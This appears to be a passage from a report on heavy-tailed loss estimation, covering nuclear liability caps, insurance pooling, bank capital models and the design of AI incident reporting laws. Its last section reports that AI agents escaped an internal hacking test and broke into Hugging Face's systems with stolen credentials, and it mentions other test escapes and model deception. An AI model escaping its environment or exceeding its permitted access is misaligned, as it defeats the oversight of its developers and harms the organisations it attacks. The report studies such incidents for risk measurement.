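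Hofert and Wüthrich conclude that no finite premium can finance unlimited cover against nuclear accidents, because the expected claim is infinite. A real insurer would go bankrupt long before it paid an infinite claim, so the fair price depends on where payments stop, either because the contract limits them or because the insurer runs out of money.

### Liability caps and government backstops

Insurers deal with this by capping what they pay. If an insurer covers only the first $500 million of each event, its expected claims are $93 million a year under the exponential curve and $165 million under the Pareto. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, even though the two curves give very different estimates for disasters. Changing α from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the Pareto figure only from $180 million to $128 million. This is why, as noted earlier, private insurers can price the first layer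 of nuclear liability without knowing much about the tail.

The United States has covered nuclear accident losses in layers since the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors must contribute, which raises the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps liability there and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further losses.

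For illustration, apply a $16 billion cap to every event in the example. The share of the expected loss that lies above the cap depends on the upper limit:

| Upper limit on losses | Share of expected loss above $16 billion |
|---|---|
| $166 billion | 45% |
| $1.66 trillion | 79% |
| $16.6 trillion | 92% |

Events this large would occur about once in 40 years worldwide, but they account for from just under half to nearly all of the expected cost. Victims or taxpayers would bear the cost above the cap.

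Critics, including Wheatley and colleagues, regard the liability cap as a subsidy because operators don't pay for the worst outcomes they could cause. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that operators should post bonds against accident costs. Defenders reply that no private company could promise to pay hundreds of billions of dollars, so removing the cap would not make more money available. Japan's experience supports the defenders, since Japanese law sets no cap on an operator's liability, but the owner of the Fukushima plant could not pay the victims without state-backed financing.

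A liability cap set at what the industry can pay barely changes who pays after a catastrophe, but it can weaken the incentive to prevent one. A bond would restore some of that incentive, but only up to the size of the bond.

Insurers now face the same question about AI. Leung and colleagues' conditions for insurability include a bounded maximum loss and independence between losses. An insurer can bound its own loss by setting a limit in the contract, but no contract can make losses independent when many customers rely on the same AI model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that insurers will offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate. For larger disasters, it suggests a mutual insurer owned by the leading AI developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a disaster happens), special liability rules and government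 backstops.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns that insurers could make a disaster worse by withdrawing afterwards. After the September 11 attacks, the collapse of terrorism insurance held up construction and grounded aircraft. The paper estimates that an AI catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew. If so, an estimate of insured losses would miss most of the harm, and the government would need to step in to keep cover available as well as to pay claims.

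### When pooling increases the risk

Insurance normally works because independent losses average out in a pool, but they don't when the mean loss is infinite. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that sharing independent Pareto losses with α at or below 1 makes each party worse off by raising the chance of having to pay more than any given amount above the minimum loss.

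A case with two companies shows why. Each faces a loss of at least $1 million with α = 1, so each has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million. If they agree to split everything equally, each pays more than $10 million whenever the total exceeds $20 million. That happens whenever either loss is above $19 million, because the other is at least $1 million. The chance of at least one loss that large is 1 − (18/19)², or 10.2%, which is already higher than the 10% each company faced without sharing. Including other cases where the total exceeds $20 million, such as two losses of $11 million, raises the chance to 11.5%.

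When two companies share their losses, each pays half of any one loss but contributes to twice as many. The smaller payments matter more when the tail is thin, but the greater frequency matters more when α is at or below 1, because half of a huge loss is still huge. Before sharing, each company in the next table has a 1% chance of losing more than it can afford.

| Tail of each loss | Chance if each keeps its own loss | Chance if two companies share equally |
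|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1% | 0.10% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 1% | 0.78% |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 1% | 1.03% |
| Pareto, α = 0.5 | 1% | 1.41% |

Larger pools magnify the effect. Embrechts, Lambrigger and Wüthrich (2009), in *Multivariate extremes and the aggregation of dependent risks*, compare the capital that a pool of n independent losses needs with the sum of what the losses would need separately. Far out in the tail, the ratio approaches

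n^(1/α − 1)

For ten losses it is 0.46 when α = 1.5, so pooling saves about half the capital. When α = 0.55 it is 6.6.

*On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) describes pooling as always pulling each party's loss towards the mean. Here the mean is infinite, so the pull is upwards. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces the basic observation to a 1965 result by the economist Eugene Fama. Chen and colleagues later showed that for Pareto losses it holds at every loss size, not only for extreme losses.

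The theorem requires the losses to have the same distribution and to be independent or tend to offset one another in a particular sense. It covers rare catastrophes as well as losses that occur every year. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later work that relaxes the requirement of identical distributions. When the mean is finite, the result can hold only in the trivial case where all the losses are always equal.

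Real losses don't meet that last condition, since each has an upper limit and therefore a finite mean, but pooling them can still be harmful. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) shows that if each loss is capped, pooling still raises the chance of exceeding any amount up to the cap times the smallest share that a party takes. With ten equal shares and a cap of $166 billion, this applies to amounts up to $16.6 billion.

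Pooling capped losses lowers an insurer's risk of failure, provided that it can pay its share of the largest possible loss. Suppose ten insurers each face one loss a year with α = 0.55, a minimum of $20 million and a cap of $166 billion. An insurer that fails if it has to pay more than $5 billion has a 4.8% chance of failing alone and about a 14% chance in the pool. An insurer that can pay up to $20 billion has a 2.2% chance of failing alone but only about a 1% chance in the pool, because it would fail only if at least two of the ten losses were very large.

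Chen and Wang describe a model by Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden in which a small amount of pooling hurts insurers and a large amount helps them. Each insurer may then prefer to stay out, which could stop a pool from forming even though all of them would gain from a large enough one.

In Chen and colleagues' model of a market, companies with infinite-mean losses never share them, though they may swap one whole loss for another. They can still gain by passing losses to outsiders who have no losses of their own and can tolerate more risk. A government backstop resembles such a transfer. It helps because the state can bear a larger loss than an insurer, not because the state diversifies the risk.

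### Bank capital models

Banks and their regulators tried to calculate capital from heavy-tailed models of losses on a large scale. Under the Basel II rules, agreed in 2004, a bank could use its own model to set the capital it held against operational losses such as fraud, lawsuits and system failures. The capital had to cover a year's losses in 999 years out of 1,000. Many banks used a compound model like the one above, with one distribution for the number of losses and another for their size.

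The tails of those losses were close to the point where the mean becomes infinite. Chen and colleagues cite Marco Moscadelli's 2004 study of more than 40,000 losses collected by the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules for banks. Across eight lines of business, α ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. It was below 1 in six of them, significantly so in two.

To see what this does to a capital figure, suppose a bank has ten losses a year above $1 million. When one loss dominates a bad year, the required capital is approximately

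L × (λ/0.001)^(1/α)

With L = $1 million and λ = 10, the required capital is $2.2 billion if α is 1.2, $10 billion if α is 1 and over $500 billion if α is 0.7. It therefore varies about 240-fold across the range of α that Moscadelli found.

A bank with ten years of data would have about 100 losses from which to estimate α, and a standard error of about 10%. If the estimate is 1, raising it by one standard error reduces the required capital to $4.3 billion, and lowering it by one standard error increases the capital to $28 billion. A single new loss of $10 billion would lower the estimate from 1 to 0.92 and more than double the required capital, to $21 billion. That loss might have happened at another bank, since banks also used shared databases to add large losses to their own data. Deciding whether it was relevant could change the required capital more than any improvement in the bank's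 controls.

The formula for pooled capital implies that a bank with eight independent lines of business, all with α = 0.8, would need about 70% more capital than the sum of the separate amounts. Banks usually expect diversification to reduce the total, because a bad year for lawsuits need not be a bad year for fraud.

In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to replace these internal models with a standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses. It had criticised the models as too complex and their results as too hard to compare between banks. The results were hard to compare partly because banks made different modelling choices, and unstable tail estimates increased the effect of each choice. The new formula gives steadier figures because it doesn't estimate the one-in-a-thousand-year loss, so their steadiness isn't evidence that the formula sets the right amount of capital.

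### Weitzman's argument

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman extended the problem of infinite means to cost-benefit analysis in a result he called the Dismal Theorem. The theorem concerns climate change but applies to any poorly understood catastrophe. Chen and colleagues mention it, and William Nordhaus's reply, as a case where standard economic reasoning fails because of heavy tails.

Weitzman starts with uncertainty about the size of the harm. He assumes that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, but that its spread is unknown and must be estimated from only a few observations. A forecast that allows for uncertainty about the spread follows a Student t distribution, which has a heavy, power-law tail.

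He then assumes, as economists often do, that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, and that its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra dollar rises exponentially, while the probability of consumption that low falls only as a power law. The expected value of a future dollar is then infinite, and society should give up almost everything today to insure against the catastrophe. This holds even though people cannot lose more than everything they have, because the infinity comes from the value of the last few dollars, not from the size of the loss.

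Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is heavy enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption falls to zero. The second condition implies that people would pay nearly all their income to remove a vanishingly small chance of ruin, which they don't do. If the harm of the worst outcome is finite, the expected harm is finite too, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is possible.

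Setting a bound is a good answer to the claim that the expected harm is infinite, but it doesn't give an analyst a number to use. Weitzman accepted that some bound must exist but argued that the result would depend heavily on it. In the nuclear example, the expected yearly loss also varies with the bound, from $1.4 billion to $11 billion.

His argument applies mainly to events that could destroy a large part of what a society has. It is weaker for accidents that are small compared with the whole economy. A loss of $166 billion is well under 1% of the world's yearly output, so it hardly changes the value of an extra dollar, and the average loss in dollars, if that average exists, is a fair measure of harm.

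### What to report when the mean is infinite

Some common measures of risk are infinite when the mean is. One is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years, which is infinite for a power law with α at or below 1. An average of simulated losses never settles on a value, just like the average of past losses. Chen and Wang recommend measures based on quantiles, which are always finite, such as the annual loss exceeded in one year out of a hundred. They also mention averaging losses between two quantiles, such as those in the worst 5% of years excluding the worst 1%.

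The next table gives four figures that exist for every tail in the example, all calculated with an assumed rate of one event a year above $20 million.

| Figure | Exponential | α = 0.7 | α = 0.55 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss above $166 billion within 50 years | Practically zero | 9% | 29% | 42% |
| Median size of the worst loss in 50 years | $0.3 billion | $9 billion | $48 billion | $104 billion |
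| Yearly loss exceeded in one year out of 100 | $0.5 billion | $15 billion | $87 billion | $200 billion |
| Expected yearly loss, counting at most $16 billion per event | $0.09 billion | $0.45 billion | $0.88 billion | $1.1 billion |

The most useful figure depends on the decision. A government planning for emergencies needs the chance of a disaster of a given size within a given period. An insurer needs the yearly loss at its chosen standard to set capital, and the expected loss up to its cap to set a premium. This capped average changes least with the choice of tail because it leaves out the part of the tail that nobody has observed. For the same reason, it should not be used as an estimate of the total cost to society.

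If a decision requires an expected total loss, the analyst can still give one, along with the upper limit it assumes and the results for limits ten times higher and lower. A quantile needs similar care. Although it is finite, it can be just as uncertain as a mean, as the bank models showed, and it does not measure how large losses could be in the years that exceed it.

An analyst who is unsure about α can report results for several values, as in the table, or combine them into one estimate by averaging the yearly probabilities. If α is equally likely to be 0.5, 0.55 or 0.7, the average yearly chance of a Fukushima-sized loss is 0.66%, or about once in 150 years. Averaging the three return periods instead gives about 260 years, which understates the risk.

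## How the choice of tail changes incident reporting

If losses are thin-tailed, a regulator can track risk using only the number of incidents and their average size. With 100 accidents a year in technology A, one year's average loss has a standard error of about 10%, so the regulator would notice within a year if the average loss doubled.

In technology B, the same two numbers can be misleading. Suppose its accidents fall from 100 a year to 50 while α drops from 1.5 to 1.2. The median loss barely changes, from $53 million to $59 million, but losses above $10 billion become almost three times as frequent, from one in 52 years to one in 19. Detecting the change from these disasters alone would take decades, but four years of recorded loss sizes would be enough. With 200 losses, an α of 1.2 can be estimated with a standard error of 0.08.

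Incident counts track risk in a technology with heavy-tailed losses as long as the distribution of loss sizes stays the same, because halving the count then halves the frequency of losses of every size. The reporting system has to collect enough data to check whether the distribution has changed.

### What each report needs

An incident report must first give the incident's size in real units. The US nuclear regulator's open database has tens of thousands of reports since 1980, but Wheatley and colleagues found no searchable measure of severity in it, which makes the database hard to use for statistics.

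The scale should also have no open-ended top category. If a form had recorded the 15 costliest nuclear events with "over $10 billion" as its highest option, four of them would fall in that category. An analyst could still estimate α by counting each of the four as $10 billion and dividing the number of exactly known losses by the sum of logarithms, which gives 11/14.1 = 0.78, close to the 0.73 from the full list. But the recorded total would be "at least $59 billion" instead of $470 billion, and nobody could test whether Chernobyl and Fukushima lie above the curve.

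Reports also need a measure of exposure, such as reactor-years or hours of agent use. Dividing the number of losses above each of several size thresholds by exposure is more useful than calculating a single rate for all incidents, which mostly describes the small ones.

Losses are harder to group into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could be counted as one incident or as one per family, and its start and end dates are unclear. The database's editors have proposed labelling repeats with the same cause and system as "variants" of a known incident. For a tail estimate, the best record includes both the shared cause and the number of victims, so that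 an insurer and an engineer can group the losses differently.

### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers would say that counting small incidents is enough, because preventing them prevents the large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official, who wrote in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Drawn as a triangle with the major injury at the top, the ratio suggests that preventing the accidents at the base also prevents those at the top. In 1969 Frank Bird used a much larger set of industrial accidents and found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses for every serious injury.

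A ratio between accidents of different sizes shows how common each size is, but not what causes them. Heinrich's original records have not survived. He applied his figures to accidents of the same kind, but later users applied the ratio to whole companies, where accidents such as a cut hand and an exploding tank have little in common.

In national figures, the ratio of injuries to deaths changes over time. From 2003 to 2019, recorded injuries and illnesses in US private industry fell by 44%, from 5.0 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of deaths at work fell by only about 13%, from 4.0 to 3.5 per 100,000. Some of the fall in injuries may be due to under-reporting, since a company that rewards managers for low counts gives them a reason to leave incidents out.

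The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 killed 15 people. An independent panel concluded that BP had treated its improving injury rate as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. When the Deepwater Horizon's well blew out in 2010, killing 11 people, managers were aboard the rig partly to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to cost a day's work. These two selected cases show that a disaster can happen despite a low injury rate, but they don't show that low rates lead to disasters.

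A thought experiment from AI safety discussions takes the objection further. A fire insurer faces claims that follow a power law with an infinite mean. After each big fire, it finds a way to prevent fires of that kind, which eventually stops the yearly fires and then the once-a-decade fires. The expected loss is still infinite, because the fires that dominate it have not happened yet. The insurer also no longer sees the moderately large fires that might have served as a warning.

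Real insurers have a maximum loss, but the point still holds when the example includes one. With α = 0.7, a minimum claim of $1 million and a maximum of $10 billion, preventing the smallest 95% of fires removes only 18% of the expected loss, compared with 80% if losses were exponentially distributed.

The example assumes that large fires have different causes from small ones. In the cascade model of nuclear accidents described earlier, every disaster begins as a small failure that happens to keep growing, so preventing half of the initial failures would prevent half of the disasters, as Heinrich's followers expect. The triangle is therefore a reasonable guide only where large accidents are small ones that grew, and an analyst can't use the shape of the tail alone to determine whether that is the case.

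### What precursor programmes add

Nuclear regulators use small events to learn about large accidents. The precursor method described earlier weights each event by its chance of ending in core damage, so a worker's broken ankle adds nothing, however often it happens, while a failed backup pump may add a lot. An event that did end in core damage should also be weighted by how likely that outcome was beforehand, because giving it a weight of 1 while also counting the near misses would count much of the same risk twice.

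The tsunami that led to the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded the Fukushima Daini plant, about 10 km to the south, but Daini's four reactors avoided an accident. Wheatley and colleagues attribute this to outstanding work by the staff and some luck, since a single outside power line had survived. A record of losses alone would give the event little importance, even though it is a very important precursor.

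Precursor analysis needs low reporting thresholds. The IAEA has recommended lowering the threshold from incidents to anomalies with little or no effect on safety. Plant operators currently share only a few significant events internationally and several more with national regulators, while thousands stay within the company.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In response to the crash, NASA started a confidential system in 1976 that lets pilots and controllers report near misses, usually without being penalised for honest mistakes. The reports are useful for finding hazards, but because reporting is voluntary, their number doesn't measure how often near misses happen.

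These programmes are good evidence against the claim that small events reveal nothing about large ones. They are less helpful with the fire example, because engineers can assign a probability only to a path they have thought of. For AI agents, the probabilities are still little more than guesses. Near misses are still worth recording now, because analysts who later have better models could apply them only to events that someone had recorded.

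### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | One death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days | No |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | Only as background to a serious incident |
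| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Injury or death from tampering with or theft of a model or from loss of control, a catastrophe, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Only the deception trigger |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has no dollar threshold. Providers generally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 for a death and two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The duty formally began on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* treats the reporting duty as already in force for AI in certain regulated products, so it is unclear how many companies have to report yet.

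A separate article covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers who sign it will comply. Their reports must include the resulting harm, the chain of events, the model's role and a root-cause analysis. They must update an unresolved case every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The updates help estimate the tail because the largest losses take longest to settle. But the code does not specify a unit for the harm. It also lets a developer put several similar incidents in one report, which hides the size of each unless the developer lists them separately. Near misses belong in a report only if they form a pattern connected with an actual serious incident.

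The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a mass-casualty weapon, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A runaway agent that caused $900 million of damage and injured nobody would not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

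New York's RAISE Act will apply from 2027 to a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the governor agreed to sign it with amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

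The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early test of these rules. Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that California's law did not cover the attack, though the European code's wording on cyberattacks seems to cover it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI then asked California to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could break through another company's security. The word "could" means the requirement would cover near misses, but monitoring for them would help outsiders only if developers also had to report what they found.

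### What a high threshold removes

Suppose AI causes 1,000 losses of at least $1 million over ten years, and their sizes follow a power law with α = 1. The table shows how many reports a regulator could expect at different loss thresholds.

| Reporting threshold | Expected reports | Standard error of α |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1,000 | 3% |
| $10 million | 100 | 10% |
| $100 million | 10 | 32% |
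| $1 billion | 1 | No usable estimate |

With a $1 billion reporting threshold, a regulator has a 37% chance of receiving no reports in the decade and could easily mistake that for safety. It would need about 500 years to collect the 50 losses that Clauset and colleagues regard as a sensible minimum.

Exemptions can also exclude the largest events. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so a strike like the one on the Minab school would probably not count, however many people died. None of the seven large losses listed earlier, from the 737 MAX crashes to the Arup fraud, would have qualified either. Most did not involve a large general-purpose model, and the payments over training data were not the kind of harm the law covers.

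Even a qualifying report may add little to a tail estimate, because California's form doesn't have to ask how large the loss was. The form is only required to ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Officials could add a field for size, since these items are a legal minimum. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the state as still making choices about implementation in November 2026. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets in what lawmakers see, according to CalMatters (2025). The state will begin publishing a summary in 2027.

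The argument for a high threshold is that the law exists to alert the authorities to emergencies, and many minor reports would get in the way. This is reasonable for the 24-hour notice but less convincing for a statistical record, for which reports can be brief and filed later. A regulator could also reduce the burden by sampling. For example, it could require a report of every loss above $100 million and of a randomly chosen tenth of the losses between $1 million and $100 million, then give each sampled loss a weight of ten. In the example above, companies would file about 109 reports instead of 1,000, and the record would still cover losses of every size.

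### Proposals for general-purpose AI

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, dams and medicines. They found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer their mistakes. They suggest that governments with both goals may need separate systems. For estimating a tail, it is best to make reports of large losses mandatory, since companies have the most reason to hide them, and to collect reports of near misses through a protected voluntary channel.

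Having several reporting channels also makes it possible to estimate how many incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, which estimated that 91% reached the aviation regulator's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. If AI developers, their customers and insurers all reported separately, the overlap between their reports would roughly indicate how many incidents none of them had recorded. To avoid incompatible forms, the European Commission (2025) aims in draft guidance to match the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible.

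Mengesha and colleagues focus on harm per unit of use. The analyst starts with a precise question of the form "among these people or systems, exposed in this way, how many harms of this kind happen in a year?" The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods and compares their growth. If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, the risk is "mitigating". If both rise, it is "escalating". When the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they advise giving no estimate.

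Their case study is about how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users who seek support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose far more, from 2 to somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of that increase probably comes from three entries that each summarise many cases, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

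Separating harm from exposure clearly improves on raw counts. But with a heavy tail, total harm depends so much on one or two events that a single disaster can change the result from "mitigating" to "escalating", and a quiet year can do the reverse, even if the technology has not changed. Applying the method separately to losses above $1 million, $10 million and $100 million would make it more stable and show whether large losses were becoming more common relative to small ones.

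### A model record

The table applies these requirements to the Hugging Face attack. The facts come from earlier sections and from KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The ranges marked "assumed" illustrate how to fill in an unknown.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| Date | July 2026 |
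| Setting | Internal test of hacking ability, with reduced safeguards |
| Cause | Agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, without human direction |
| Role of AI | Main cause |
| Grouping | One event with about 700 agents; linked to other escapes from tests in 2026 |
| Organisations harmed | At least one |
| Deaths and injuries | None reported |
| Response and repair | $1 million to $50 million (assumed) |
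| Legal costs and penalties | $0 to $200 million (assumed; California's lawsuit is pending) |
| Chance that such access would cause a loss above $1 billion | 0.1% to 10% (assumed) |
| Exposure | About 1,200 agents in this test; number of comparable runs elsewhere unknown |
| How it came to light | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it |
| Last revised | 5 December 2026; revise when the lawsuit ends |

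The total loss is then between $1 million and $250 million. Mengesha and colleagues would not use a range that wide for a yearly trend, but it is good enough for a tail estimate. Suppose an analyst has 50 other losses above $1 million, which give an estimate of α = 1. Adding this loss at $1 million raises the estimate to 1.02, and adding it at $250 million lowers it to 0.92. Both changes are smaller than the standard error of 0.14, so reporting a rough range is much more useful than leaving the loss blank.

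The chance of a much larger loss matters more and is harder to estimate. It adds between 0.001 and 0.1 to the expected number of billion-dollar losses. To narrow that range, investigators would need to record which systems the agents could reach, what they could have changed there, and which safeguards were still working when Hugging Face noticed the agents.
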